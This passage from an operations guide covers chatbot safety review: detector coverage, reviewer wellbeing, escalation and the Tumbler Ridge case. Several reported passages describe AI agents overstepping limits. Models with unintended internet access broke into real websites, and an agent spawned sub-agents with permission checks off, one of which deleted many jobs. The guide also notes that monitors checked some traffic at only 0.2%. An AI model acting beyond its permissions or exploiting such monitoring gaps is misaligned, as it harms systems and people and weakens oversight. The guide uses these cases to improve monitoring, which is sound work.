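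Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not check any exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could keep out someone seeking a weapon.

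The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Nothing reached a reviewer, and nobody could find the missing flags without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic still had those transcripts, so it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

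| Source of the transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Contractors whose job was to attack the model's safeguards | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last row and a random 30 from the contractors who were testing safeguards. They found a few with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

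That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which nobody can measure from the marked transcripts alone. Anthropic itself concluded, less reassuringly, that other gaps like this one are now more likely to exist. Its previous risk report, published in February while the classifiers were off, did not consider the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

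Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was troubled by such mistakes and by how long they last. The commentary cites test runs in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. Anthropic found these incidents only when it reviewed old runs after similar events at OpenAI.

A control chart would not have caught the classifier failure, because it detects changes from the usual level, and on this pipeline that level had been zero from the start.

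### Coverage and signs of life

The dashboard therefore has to show what each detector checked as well as what it found. Coverage is the number of conversations a detector checked divided by the total that took place. That total must come from a source the detector can't affect, such as the chatbot's log or computing bill. The list of routes into the chatbot should come from there too, because a list of working detectors will leave out any route that has no detector.

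If the example's detector stopped on the phone app, the display would look like this:

| Route | Conversations | Checked | Flags | Last test caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1,662 | Today, 06:00 |
| Phone app | 20,000 | 0 | Unknown | Nine days ago |

The flags column shows "unknown" because a zero would suggest that someone had looked. For the same reason, a missing value should never appear in green. The coverage column would reveal the failure on the first day, while the control chart might take two months. The column would also work if the app had launched without the detector, in which case the chart would show no drop.

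Many systems deliberately check only some of their traffic, and the dashboard should show that share. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates at which Anthropic's automated monitors checked different kinds of internal use, from all of the model's extended reasoning in common agent software down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. According to rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misaligned behaviour all occurred where the rate was 0.2%. At that rate, a detector in the running example would check 200 conversations a week, including a serious one about every five weeks, so a week with no problems found would be very weak evidence that there were none.

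In another incident described by rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People learned of the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

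Even with full coverage, a software error may make a detector return "harmless" for every conversation. The phone app normally produces about 59 flags a day, so a single day without any is almost certainly a fault. But a detector for something that turns up twice a year has about a 16% chance of finding nothing in eleven months even when it works perfectly.

Such a detector needs a regular check that it is still running. At least once a day, the system can send a fixed message that the detector must catch, through each route separately, and record the time of the last success. The message should be easy to catch, because it tests only whether the detector is running. Planted test conversations check whether realistic cases make it all the way to a reviewer. A failed daily check should alert whoever maintains the detector, since the reviewer on call can't repair it.

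The Anthropic case also suggests having separate switches for blocking and recording. A team sometimes has good reason to stop a detector from blocking messages, for example while testing a new threshold, but the detector can keep flagging conversations in the background. If someone has to exempt a route completely, the dashboard should show the exemption with that person's name and an end date. The detector should come back on after that date unless somebody renews the exemption.

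## Protecting reviewers from disturbing content

Several methods that help the three reviewers find serious conversations also give them more upsetting material to read. The 16 cases of possible danger to life take each reviewer about 27 minutes a week. If two people read each of those cases and everyone spends an hour a week on practice cases, half of them serious, each reviewer's time on serious cases rises to about 83 minutes.

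Most evidence on how disturbing content affects people comes from social media moderators, who often see it for hours a day, in pictures as well as words.

### What moderators describe

For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence and Bifulco (2023) interviewed 11 people from eight countries whose jobs included viewing child sexual abuse material. Images from work came into their minds involuntarily, sometimes when they were near children or having sex with a partner. A couple of them avoided children. Many had learned over the first few months to switch off their feelings at work, and some wondered whether this ability meant something was wrong with them. They also described becoming more cynical about other people. Some said at first that the job had not affected them, but described problems when the interviewers asked further.

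Psychologists use the term "secondary traumatic stress" for this kind of reaction to other people's trauma. It resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and constant alertness. The standard American diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of PTSD in people who repeatedly encounter disturbing details through their work, even on a screen.

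### How common the harm is

*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021), a literature review, reported that nobody had yet measured how common PTSD was among moderators. Two of its five authors worked for TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) still found only a few recent studies and little agreement on what to measure.

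For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in earlier research that used an anonymous online survey. People hurt by the job have more reason to answer an open survey, which may explain part of the gap. The earlier group was also older and had done the job for longer. The work doesn't harm everyone, and half of the company's moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

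*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, the moderators spent three hours a day on distressing material and reported 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks. About 26% scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, and almost half scored above the cut-off for depression.

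Questionnaires produce false alarms, just as detectors do. In a second sample, trained interviewers also assessed 19 American moderators and 26 other technology workers, such as data labellers:

| | Moderators | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD diagnosed in an interview | 5% | 0% |
| Above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression | 42% | 31% |
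| Current mood disorder diagnosed in an interview | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression at some point in their lives | 58% | 27% |

Five moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The difference between the two groups' questionnaire results could be due to chance. The interviews showed a clearer difference in mood disorders, but nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some may already have been depressed. Surveys of current staff can also understate the harm because they miss people who left when the work made them ill.

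In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators who had developed PTSD at work. Thirty former moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and the outsourcing company Samasource for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Meta was still facing pressure over its Kenyan moderators' mental health in November 2026 (Ngugi (2026), *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Doctors at a Barcelona hospital have published a case of PTSD in a moderator (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*).

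These cases are evidence that some moderators become seriously ill. Even if a doctor had diagnosed every claimant, the cases wouldn't show how common this is, because people tend to join a lawsuit or visit a clinic when they are already unwell. Other working conditions may contribute, and the Kenyan claim alleges abuse and intimidation as well as trauma.

### Reading text instead of seeing images

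There is much less evidence about text alone. Some of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees found text more disturbing than images. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a project in which labelling ordinary news articles gave people nightmares.

In Kenya, workers labelled disturbing passages for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT safer. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported that people who had worked on ChatGPT joined moderators for Meta and TikTok in demanding that technology companies acknowledge the harm this work does to people. The labellers' complaints suggest that text alone can cause distress, but they don't show how many labellers it harmed.

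One experiment gives a rough idea of the short-term effect. For *HateBuffer* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues asked 80 Korean speakers to judge 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Among the 20 people who read the comments with their wording unchanged, average mood fell from 12 to 2 in about 18 minutes, on a scale from −24 to 24. No group judged only harmless comments, so tedium may account for part of the fall. The researchers last measured mood straight after the task, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

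People in flagged chatbot conversations are describing their own lives, often over many turns, and may still be in danger, which makes this material different from hateful comments and violent videos. One moderator in Spence and Bifulco's study coped by treating the material as a TV series to analyse. Another felt a duty to keep watching a child in a recording so that the child would not be alone. A chatbot reviewer working out what a pupil means by a goodbye has to imagine the pupil's state of mind, which makes it harder to keep a distance. But the reviewer can often get help for the pupil, while a moderator may see a recording years after the event. It is unclear which difference matters more.

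Red-teamers, who try to make an AI model produce harmful content and document it, also read disturbing chatbot conversations. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their exposure with that of moderators. But red-teamers write the user's side themselves, so they know no real user is in danger.

### Blurring, greyscale and muted sound

Researchers have tested most protective tools on images. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tried greyscale and blurring in live review queues at Google. Greyscale improved reviewers' mood while still letting them flag the most violent images effectively, but blurring irritated them.

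Das and colleagues tested blurring by asking online workers to sort nine images each as sexual, graphic or safe. A strong blur that workers could not remove cut accuracy by 27 percentage points. When workers could reveal a small area by moving the mouse over it, accuracy and speed stayed close to those for unblurred images.

This version also seemed less tiring. Of the workers who used it, 18% agreed that such a job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 51% of those who had to click to reveal each area. These answers are predictions by people who had tried the work for only a few minutes. The study found no significant difference in the balance of good and bad feelings during the task.

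Video moderators had fewer negative emotions when software turned the footage into a cartoon or mixed in pleasant videos, according to *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*. The evidence for muting sound is weaker. *AURA* (2024) lists muting among the ways to reduce exposure, along with blocking out faces and controlling a video's speed.

Facebook gave moderators settings to blur images and mute sound in 2019, and its settlement the next year required it to provide protective tools. That requirement doesn't show that the tools work, and companies seldom publish results. Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, for example, mentions wellbeing options in the company's moderation software but doesn't report their effects.

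A chatbot team can use these tools directly if people can upload pictures or talk to the bot. The team could show reviewers pictures in greyscale, with a blur that clears under the mouse pointer. For a voice conversation, reviewers could start with the transcript and play the recording only if they need to hear the person's tone.

### Protective tools for text

Greyscale has no exact equivalent for text, because text disturbs people through its meaning. The nearest substitutes are these:

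| Tool for images or video | Text equivalent | Evidence from people judging text |
|---|---|---|
| Warning screen | Label such as "self-harm, explicit detail" | No separate test |
| Blur that lifts on request | Collapsed passage | Some people liked having time to prepare, but mood was no better |
| Greyscale or cartoon effect | Milder wording | Comments seemed less hateful, but mood was no better |
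| Still frame before a video | Neutral summary before the raw text | No separate test |
| Stopping a video early | Stopping once the decision is clear | No separate test |

The closest test is an experiment by Park and colleagues, in which one group read the original comments with the key words marked. A second group saw the same comments with the target of the abuse covered. A third saw milder words in place of the offensive ones. The last group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

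| | Original | Target covered | Milder words | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in mood | 10.1 points | 8.0 points | 10.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Severity rating of hateful comments, out of 5 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Time for 100 comments | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 26 minutes | 25 minutes |

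No version significantly improved mood or fatigue, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but mood fell slightly more in the two groups that saw milder words than in the first group. The comments seemed less hateful to those groups, but they took about 40% longer, partly because they were trying to guess the original wording. In the running example, a similar delay on all 276 cases would add about nine hours a week.

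Even so, 75% of the people who rated the milder wording agreed that it had protected their wellbeing. A team that only asks reviewers whether they like a tool may therefore keep one that does little for them. Longer use could give different results, since the participants worked for less than an hour and few had ever been moderators.

A label and a collapsed passage are simple enough for a small team to try. One click should open the whole passage, because the design that needed many clicks was the most tiring in the image experiment. Reviewers should also be able to switch the feature off, since some may find the extra click more annoying than the text.

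Reviewers can stop reading early when they have enough evidence to escalate. In the bicycle conversation, turns 11, 13 and 41 are enough. Someone else can check the bot's answers later. Stopping early is much less safe when the reviewer wants to dismiss a case, because the unread part may contain something like turn 11.

### When milder wording hides urgency

Softening the text can also make a case look less serious than it is. People who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones roughly a third of a point lower out of five. This had little effect in the experiment because they only had to decide whether to keep or delete each comment. In a chatbot queue, severity also determines how soon somebody responds.

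If a pupil writes that after Saturday nobody will have to worry about them any more, a milder version might read "The pupil feels like a burden to others", which is a fair description of the pupil's mood but leaves out the day and the suggestion of a goodbye. Some of Park and colleagues' participants had a similar problem with insults. When they looked back at comments they had kept, they wanted to delete some that contained slurs the software had covered or replaced.

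In every case of possible danger to life, the team should show reviewers the exact words, with at most a label before them, and never replace them with an AI summary. Collapsing passages or softening the wording is safer for material such as sexual insults aimed at the bot, because reviewers can usually choose the right action without reading every word.

### Time limits, breaks and support

Employers also try to protect reviewers through the way they organise the work. Few of the usual measures have been through a trial:

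| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Limits on exposure time | Surveys, with mixed results |
| A break of 7.5 minutes after 50 minutes of review | Standard advice |
| Pleasant pictures during breaks | An experiment with text, which found little benefit |
| Mixing upsetting and ordinary cases | Custom |
| Letting reviewers skip a type of case | Custom |
| Counselling | Surveys, with mixed results |
| Talking to other people about the work | Surveys |
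| Playing Tetris after viewing | A randomised trial in an emergency department |

The surveys give some support to limiting exposure. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the number of hours a day made no significant difference, but most participants spent about four hours or less on such content, perhaps because employers already limited it. The example team can't learn from either survey whether 27 minutes a week is safer than 83.

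If the three reviewers share the 16 most urgent cases evenly, each will read about one every working day. The team could instead rotate, with one person taking all of that day's most urgent cases so that the other two have none. Each person would then see upsetting content on fewer days, but the total amount would stay the same. Nobody has tested this on a team this small.

Mixing upsetting and ordinary cases may make a shift easier to bear, but reviewers may notice rare cases better if they read them separately. A compromise is to read the serious cases in a short block, then move on to ordinary ones, such as complaints about wrong opening times. Urgent alerts will sometimes interrupt this order.

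Cheerful pictures may add little to reviewers' breaks. In *Awe versus Aww*, pictures of baby animals or grand landscapes shown during breaks had little effect on more than 300 experienced moderators judging 200 invented text posts. Those who had been moderators for longer had a more negative experience, which suggests that the effects of the work build up over time.

Playing Tetris soon after a shock is meant to prevent intrusive memories by giving the mind other shapes to picture. Spence and Bifulco cite a trial by Iyadurai and colleagues (2018), which tested the game on people in an emergency department after a trauma. Reviewers can also form mental pictures from text they read. Among the international moderators who reported exposure to trauma, those who thought more in images had worse PTSD symptoms. But a goodbye message may leave a reviewer with a worry instead of a picture, and the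 trial doesn't show whether a game would help with that. A team could offer Tetris but shouldn't rely on it.

The evidence on counselling is hard to interpret. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 40% of moderators said the wellbeing service had improved their mental health, and 61% said it made them feel heard or valued. Moderators who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. The survey could have missed a benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to see a counsellor.

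Moderators who worried about the service's confidentiality were clearly more distressed than those who did not. The worry may have kept them from getting help, or distressed people may worry more about who will find out. Steiger and colleagues also cite press reports that employers pressured counsellors to share what moderators had told them.

Talking about the work may help. Among the international moderators, those who had told more people about their job had milder symptoms of depression, though this may be because people who are already unwell talk less. Gauthier and colleagues found no such link in the smaller American sample. Chatbot reviewers have to protect users' privacy, but they can tell a friend or partner "I read something very sad today" without describing the conversation. They can discuss the details with colleagues who have access to the case.

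### Three reviewers and one phone

A large company can move a moderator to another queue for a month. In a team of three, if one reviewer stops taking cases of possible danger to life, the other two each go from about five of these cases a week to eight. A reviewer who knows this may not ask to skip them. It would help to agree on cover in advance, let people swap without giving a reason, and train somebody outside the team as a reserve, such as the nurse or a deputy head in a school.

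Anonymous wellbeing surveys don't work in a team of three reviewers. If the manager is one of the three and sees the average score, they need only one colleague's answer to work out the other's. It is better to give reviewers a short list of warning signs for their own use, such as upsetting intrusive memories or drinking to cope. The counsellor should come from outside the organisation and leave reviewers' names and session dates off the bills.

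On-call work may harm reviewers more than the queue does, because about 14 of the 16 most urgent cases arrive outside working hours, about five of them between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A reviewer at home and half asleep will then read the week's most upsetting messages alone, with a 30-minute limit.

If the reviewers take turns by the week, one person will receive all 14 alerts, or about two a day. Changing over every day or two would share the alerts among reviewers and leave each with fewer broken nights in a row. After a night alert, a colleague should take over the case in the morning, and the person who answered should start late and read no more cases of that kind that day. The reviewer on call also needs the number of a second person to ring, even when the decision seems clear.

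These rules still leave three people covering every night of the year. A better solution is to pay an outside crisis service to answer alerts on at least some nights, after checking that its staff can see enough of the conversation to judge it.

Employers can also offer support instead of reducing the workload. Steiger and colleagues cite the psychologist Stefania Pifer, who advises technology companies on moderator care and criticises employers who offer yoga and counselling but ignore the harm that rigid quotas may do and the effect of not letting people leave their desks. This matters because, in both samples studied by Gauthier and colleagues, people who thought less of their workplace's culture were more depressed, though depression can also make a workplace seem worse.

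The example team has no quotas, but filling its spare hours could cause the same problem. Lowering the second-stage check's threshold from middle to low would more than double the time spent reading the queue. Extra practice sessions and second readings also take time from the people who answer the phone at night. Before adding more work, the manager should count the upsetting cases each person has read that week, including those read at night.

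## Escalation from reviewer to action

A reviewer who recognises a possible goodbye message still has to get help to the person who wrote it. In the bicycle conversation, somebody has to judge how soon the pupil may be in danger, decide whom to call, find the number and make the call. In a small team, one person may have to do all of this from home at ten at night.

### The first half hour

The team should write its criteria in advance, because a tired reviewer who has to invent them at night may wait for more evidence. One workable rule for a school is to escalate whenever a pupil says or implies that they may die or seriously hurt someone, even if they mention no method or date. The example team allows 30 minutes from the arrival of such a case to a decision, which it could divide like this:

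| Step | What the screen shows | Minutes since arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer opens the case | Flagged turns, written criteria and a running clock | 10 |
| Reviewer escalates | One button and the name of the person on duty | 15 |
| Second person reads it | The original words, with the first opinion hidden | 25 |
| They choose an action | Permitted actions and phone numbers | 30 |
| Someone makes contact | What to say and what to leave out | Straight afterwards |

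Pressing the escalation button once should alert the person on duty, stop the scheduled deletion of the conversation and start the written record. The measured response time should include the time the case waited before the reviewer opened it.

If nobody acknowledges an alert within five minutes, the system should call a backup. Suppose each person answers 90% of alerts in time. With 16 alerts a week, one person would miss about 1.6 of them. With a backup, the team would miss about one every six weeks, and with a third person, about one every 14 months. These figures assume that people miss alerts independently, which is optimistic at night, when all of them may be asleep.

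The form should take a minute or two and separate what the reviewer knows from what they are guessing. For the bicycle conversation, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may be in danger? | The pupil |
| What did they write? | Turns 11, 13 and 41, copied exactly |
| How soon? | After Saturday, and today is Thursday |
| Have they mentioned a method? | No |
| Is there any sign that home is unsafe? | Not in this conversation |
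| What did the bot do? | Helped with the note and offered no crisis line |
| What is still unknown? | Whether anyone else knows |

After the decision, the reviewer records who made it, why, any disagreement, and when to look at the case again. A decision to do nothing needs the same record.

### When a second opinion helps

A second opinion can prevent needless calls or missed emergencies, depending on the rule for combining the two judgements. Suppose four of the 16 urgent cases each week are real emergencies, and each reviewer escalates 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a year would look like this:

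| Rule | Emergencies missed, of 208 | Needless escalations, of 624 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21 | 125 |
| Both must agree | 40 | 25 |
| Either can escalate | 2 | 225 |

Two people will often misread the same conversation in the same way, so the real differences would be smaller. But requiring both reviewers to agree would still tend to miss more people in danger. The team could let either reviewer start a low-risk step, such as a call to the school's child protection lead, and require both to agree before anyone calls the police. If the second reviewer doesn't answer, the first should be able to decide alone.

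### Whom to contact

Each action needs its own threshold, because a needless police visit does far more harm than a needless crisis-line number. If h is the harm of acting when there is no danger, and b is the harm that acting prevents when there is, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above:

h / (h + b)

With invented values for the ratio of b to h, the thresholds are:

| Action | b compared with h | Act above |
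|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line in the chat | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Send a message from a named person | 100 times | 1% |
| Phone a parent or trusted contact | 10 times | 9% |
| Ask the police to visit | 3 times | 25% |

The bot can show the crisis line before anyone reads the case. It should never tell the user that a person has been alerted unless the system has confirmed it, because a user who believes a false promise may stop looking for help. Allan Brooks, who received the false promise mentioned earlier, was trying to report the chatbot itself, according to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). A working report button beside the chat would have given him a way to do that.

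Parents are often the right people to call about a child, but they may also be the reason the child is in danger. The reviewer should check for signs of abuse before anyone calls them, and ideally someone who knows the family should make the call. In OpenAI's system, parents can't read a teenager's conversations, and an alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. The school could follow the same rule by telling the parent about turns 11 and 41 and leaving out what the pupil wrote about friends.

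Adults may have nobody who can receive an alert. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who talked to the chatbot for months before her death. Her mother learned of this only afterward, when a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations on the woman's laptop. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive notifications. This would help only users who choose someone before a crisis, so a small service could ask for a contact when people sign up.

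Calling the police makes most sense when danger seems close and nobody else can reach the person in time. It can also go badly, because officers at the door may frighten someone already in crisis. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police in 2025, but heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* presented OpenAI's announcement as a disclosure that the company reads private chats and has a connection to the authorities. People who expect a police visit may stop telling the chatbot that they are in danger, though nobody has measured how many do.

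### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting violent misuse flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account. CP24 (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police but decided the interactions did not warrant it.

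On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and injured 27 in a mass shooting in the town, then died from a self-inflicted wound. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with information about the account. The company told 1News (2026) that its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

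The shooting doesn't prove that OpenAI's decision not to call the police was unreasonable at the time, and nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented an attack in February. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for similar messages, and two of the account holders would go on to attack someone. Referring all 1,000 would bring the police to 998 people who would never have attacked anyone. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the conflict between public safety and protection from surveillance by companies and governments.

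The stronger criticism is that a ban does very little to reduce the danger to other people. It ends the conversation, so the company can no longer see what the person does next, and it brings in nobody who could help or intervene. A team that decides to ban a user over violence in their messages but tells nobody else should have to record why. It should also set a date to check for a new account or new information.

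The threshold may have been too narrow if it required a detailed plan. OpenAI's criteria of April 2026, published 11 weeks after the shooting, still require an imminent and credible risk, but they don't require the user to have mentioned a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Suppose a target, a means and a time each appear independently in 60% of real plots. A rule that required all three would catch 22% of plots, while a rule that required any one would catch 94%. Plotters who mention one detail are more likely to mention the others, so the true gap would be smaller. The looser rule would also flag more people who are writing fiction.

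OpenAI has since added a step between a ban and a police referral. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company was also working on alerts for temporary pauses, which it may impose when ChatGPT has ended several of a user's chats for fixating on violence.

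### Judging a threat from text

Structured threat assessment is a method for judging whether someone who has alarmed others is moving towards violence. Assessors work through fixed questions about grievances, planning, access to weapons, recent losses and people who could help, then make a judgement instead of adding up a score. Guidelines that the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues developed for American schools distinguish threats made in passing anger from those with lasting intent. Assessors tell the two apart largely by talking to the pupil and to witnesses.

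A chatbot reviewer has only the text. A transcript may contain months of unguarded writing that an interviewer would rarely get, but it seldom shows whether there is a gun in the house. There is little research on how accurately anyone can assess a threat from chatbot conversations alone, so the use of threat assessment in schools is weak support for using it on transcripts alone. OpenAI says it applies structured criteria in its deeper investigations but gives no figures for how well they work.

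A small team can still use the questions to list what it doesn't know. If the reviewer of a threatening conversation can answer only two of the five, the next step is to find someone who can answer the others. At a school, that might be a form tutor who knows that the pupil was suspended last week. The team should treat the result as a reason to ask for help, and leave any prediction of violence to trained assessors.

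### Failing to detect and failing to act

Help can fail to arrive even when every detector works, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy:

| What went wrong | Example | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was looking | OpenAI before it searched chats for self-harm | Build a detector |
| Flags reached nobody | Adam Raine's chats, according to his family | Send flags to a person |
| Reviewers were too slow | The OpenAI team described by the Pulitzer Center | Add staff or filter the queue better |
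| People read the case but called nobody | Tumbler Ridge | Criteria and further actions |
| The alert did not arrive | ChatGPT's parental alerts in outside tests | Test the whole route |

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025. According to their lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week to more than 20. The family says nobody intervened. OpenAI replied publicly that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. If the counts are right, a rule that sent any account with a rising number of flags to a reviewer might have helped, while a more sensitive detector would have made little difference.

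In the Pulitzer Center's report on OpenAI's review team, a reviewer named Sarah felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. According to the report's headline, the team read the darkest chats "too late to help". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's published procedure, because a team can follow careful steps and still be too late if it has too few people.

Users' own reports can fail in the same way. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. Someone at OpenAI may have read the 19 unanswered reports, but a frightened 13-year-old wouldn't know that. A small team should answer every report about danger, even if only to say when a person will read it.

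### What 200 police referrals can show

OpenAI's more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 come to about 15 a week. Set against the more than 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. This shows that referrals are rare, but not whether they are too rare. All three of these invented situations would produce the same total:

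| Real plots referred | Needless referrals | Real plots not referred | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 150 | 50 | 1,350 | 75% | 10% |
| 20 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 50% |

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

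As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One, from a local television station, covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

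The published facts don't show whether the referral saved a child's life or led to an innocent man spending nearly eight weeks in custody. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not see whether the bot had suggested or encouraged a violent story. A team that refers a case should send both sides of the relevant exchange and clearly mark which words came from the user.

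A small team can publish a breakdown of its escalations, which is more useful than a total. For one quarter, the example team might report that it read 208 urgent cases and made 52 calls, of which 30 confirmed a danger, 15 proved unnecessary and seven had an unknown outcome. It should also report the median and longest times to a decision. A small school would have to keep such a report internal, because pupils could guess who was in it.

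### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots and suicide mostly regulate what the bot does. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing the bot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals the bot made.

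New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a person to read the conversation or phone anyone. A customer service bot falls outside California's definition, and a homework chatbot may too, depending on how it is built.

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. In other emergencies, under section 2702, a provider may, but does not have to, disclose a conversation to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

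Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities. Suicidal thoughts alone would not normally trigger this duty, because they aren't a crime. It is also not always clear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act also requires hosting services to accept and acknowledge reports of illegal content, and OpenAI says it takes outside reports partly because of this requirement. The unanswered reports in Dublin don't prove a breach, since harmful advice about self-harm isn't always illegal.

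Schools usually have separate child protection duties, and more chatbot laws are likely. A team should ask a lawyer which rules apply where its users live and add the answer to the criteria on the reviewer's screen, so that reviewers don't have to look up the law during the 30 minutes.

### When nobody is on duty

If the three reviewers all work from nine to one on weekdays, a message that arrives at five past one on Friday will wait almost 68 hours. If the bicycle conversation took place on a Friday afternoon, no reviewer would read about Saturday until Monday morning.

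A team without night cover shouldn't promise a 30-minute limit at all hours. It can promise 30 minutes during reading hours, state those hours where users will see them, and have the bot give immediate help at other times. If a pupil writes something alarming on a Friday night, the bot could reply that nobody at the school will read the chat before Monday at nine, and give the number of a crisis line that is open now. This may be hard to read, but it is safer than letting the pupil think that help is coming.

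The school could also switch the chatbot off when nobody is on duty. That would prevent messages from going unread, but pupils would lose homework help in the evening, and someone in distress might turn to another chatbot that has no link to the school. Leaving it on is defensible if the crisis message works every time, which the team can check with planted tests at weekends. The head teacher or trustees should make this choice and sign it, so that the reviewer who opens the queue on Monday isn't blamed for the hours the school chose not to staff.

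## Review practices that last in trust-and-safety operations

A team of three can set up a queue, a case screen and an escalation rule within a few months. Keeping its decisions consistent for years takes further routine work, and each routine can decay without anyone noticing. Here is what six of them might cost the example team, counting every five minutes of work as one reading:

| Practice | Readings a week | How it decays |
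|---|---|---|
| Known-answer cases | 24 | Reviewers recognise the tests |
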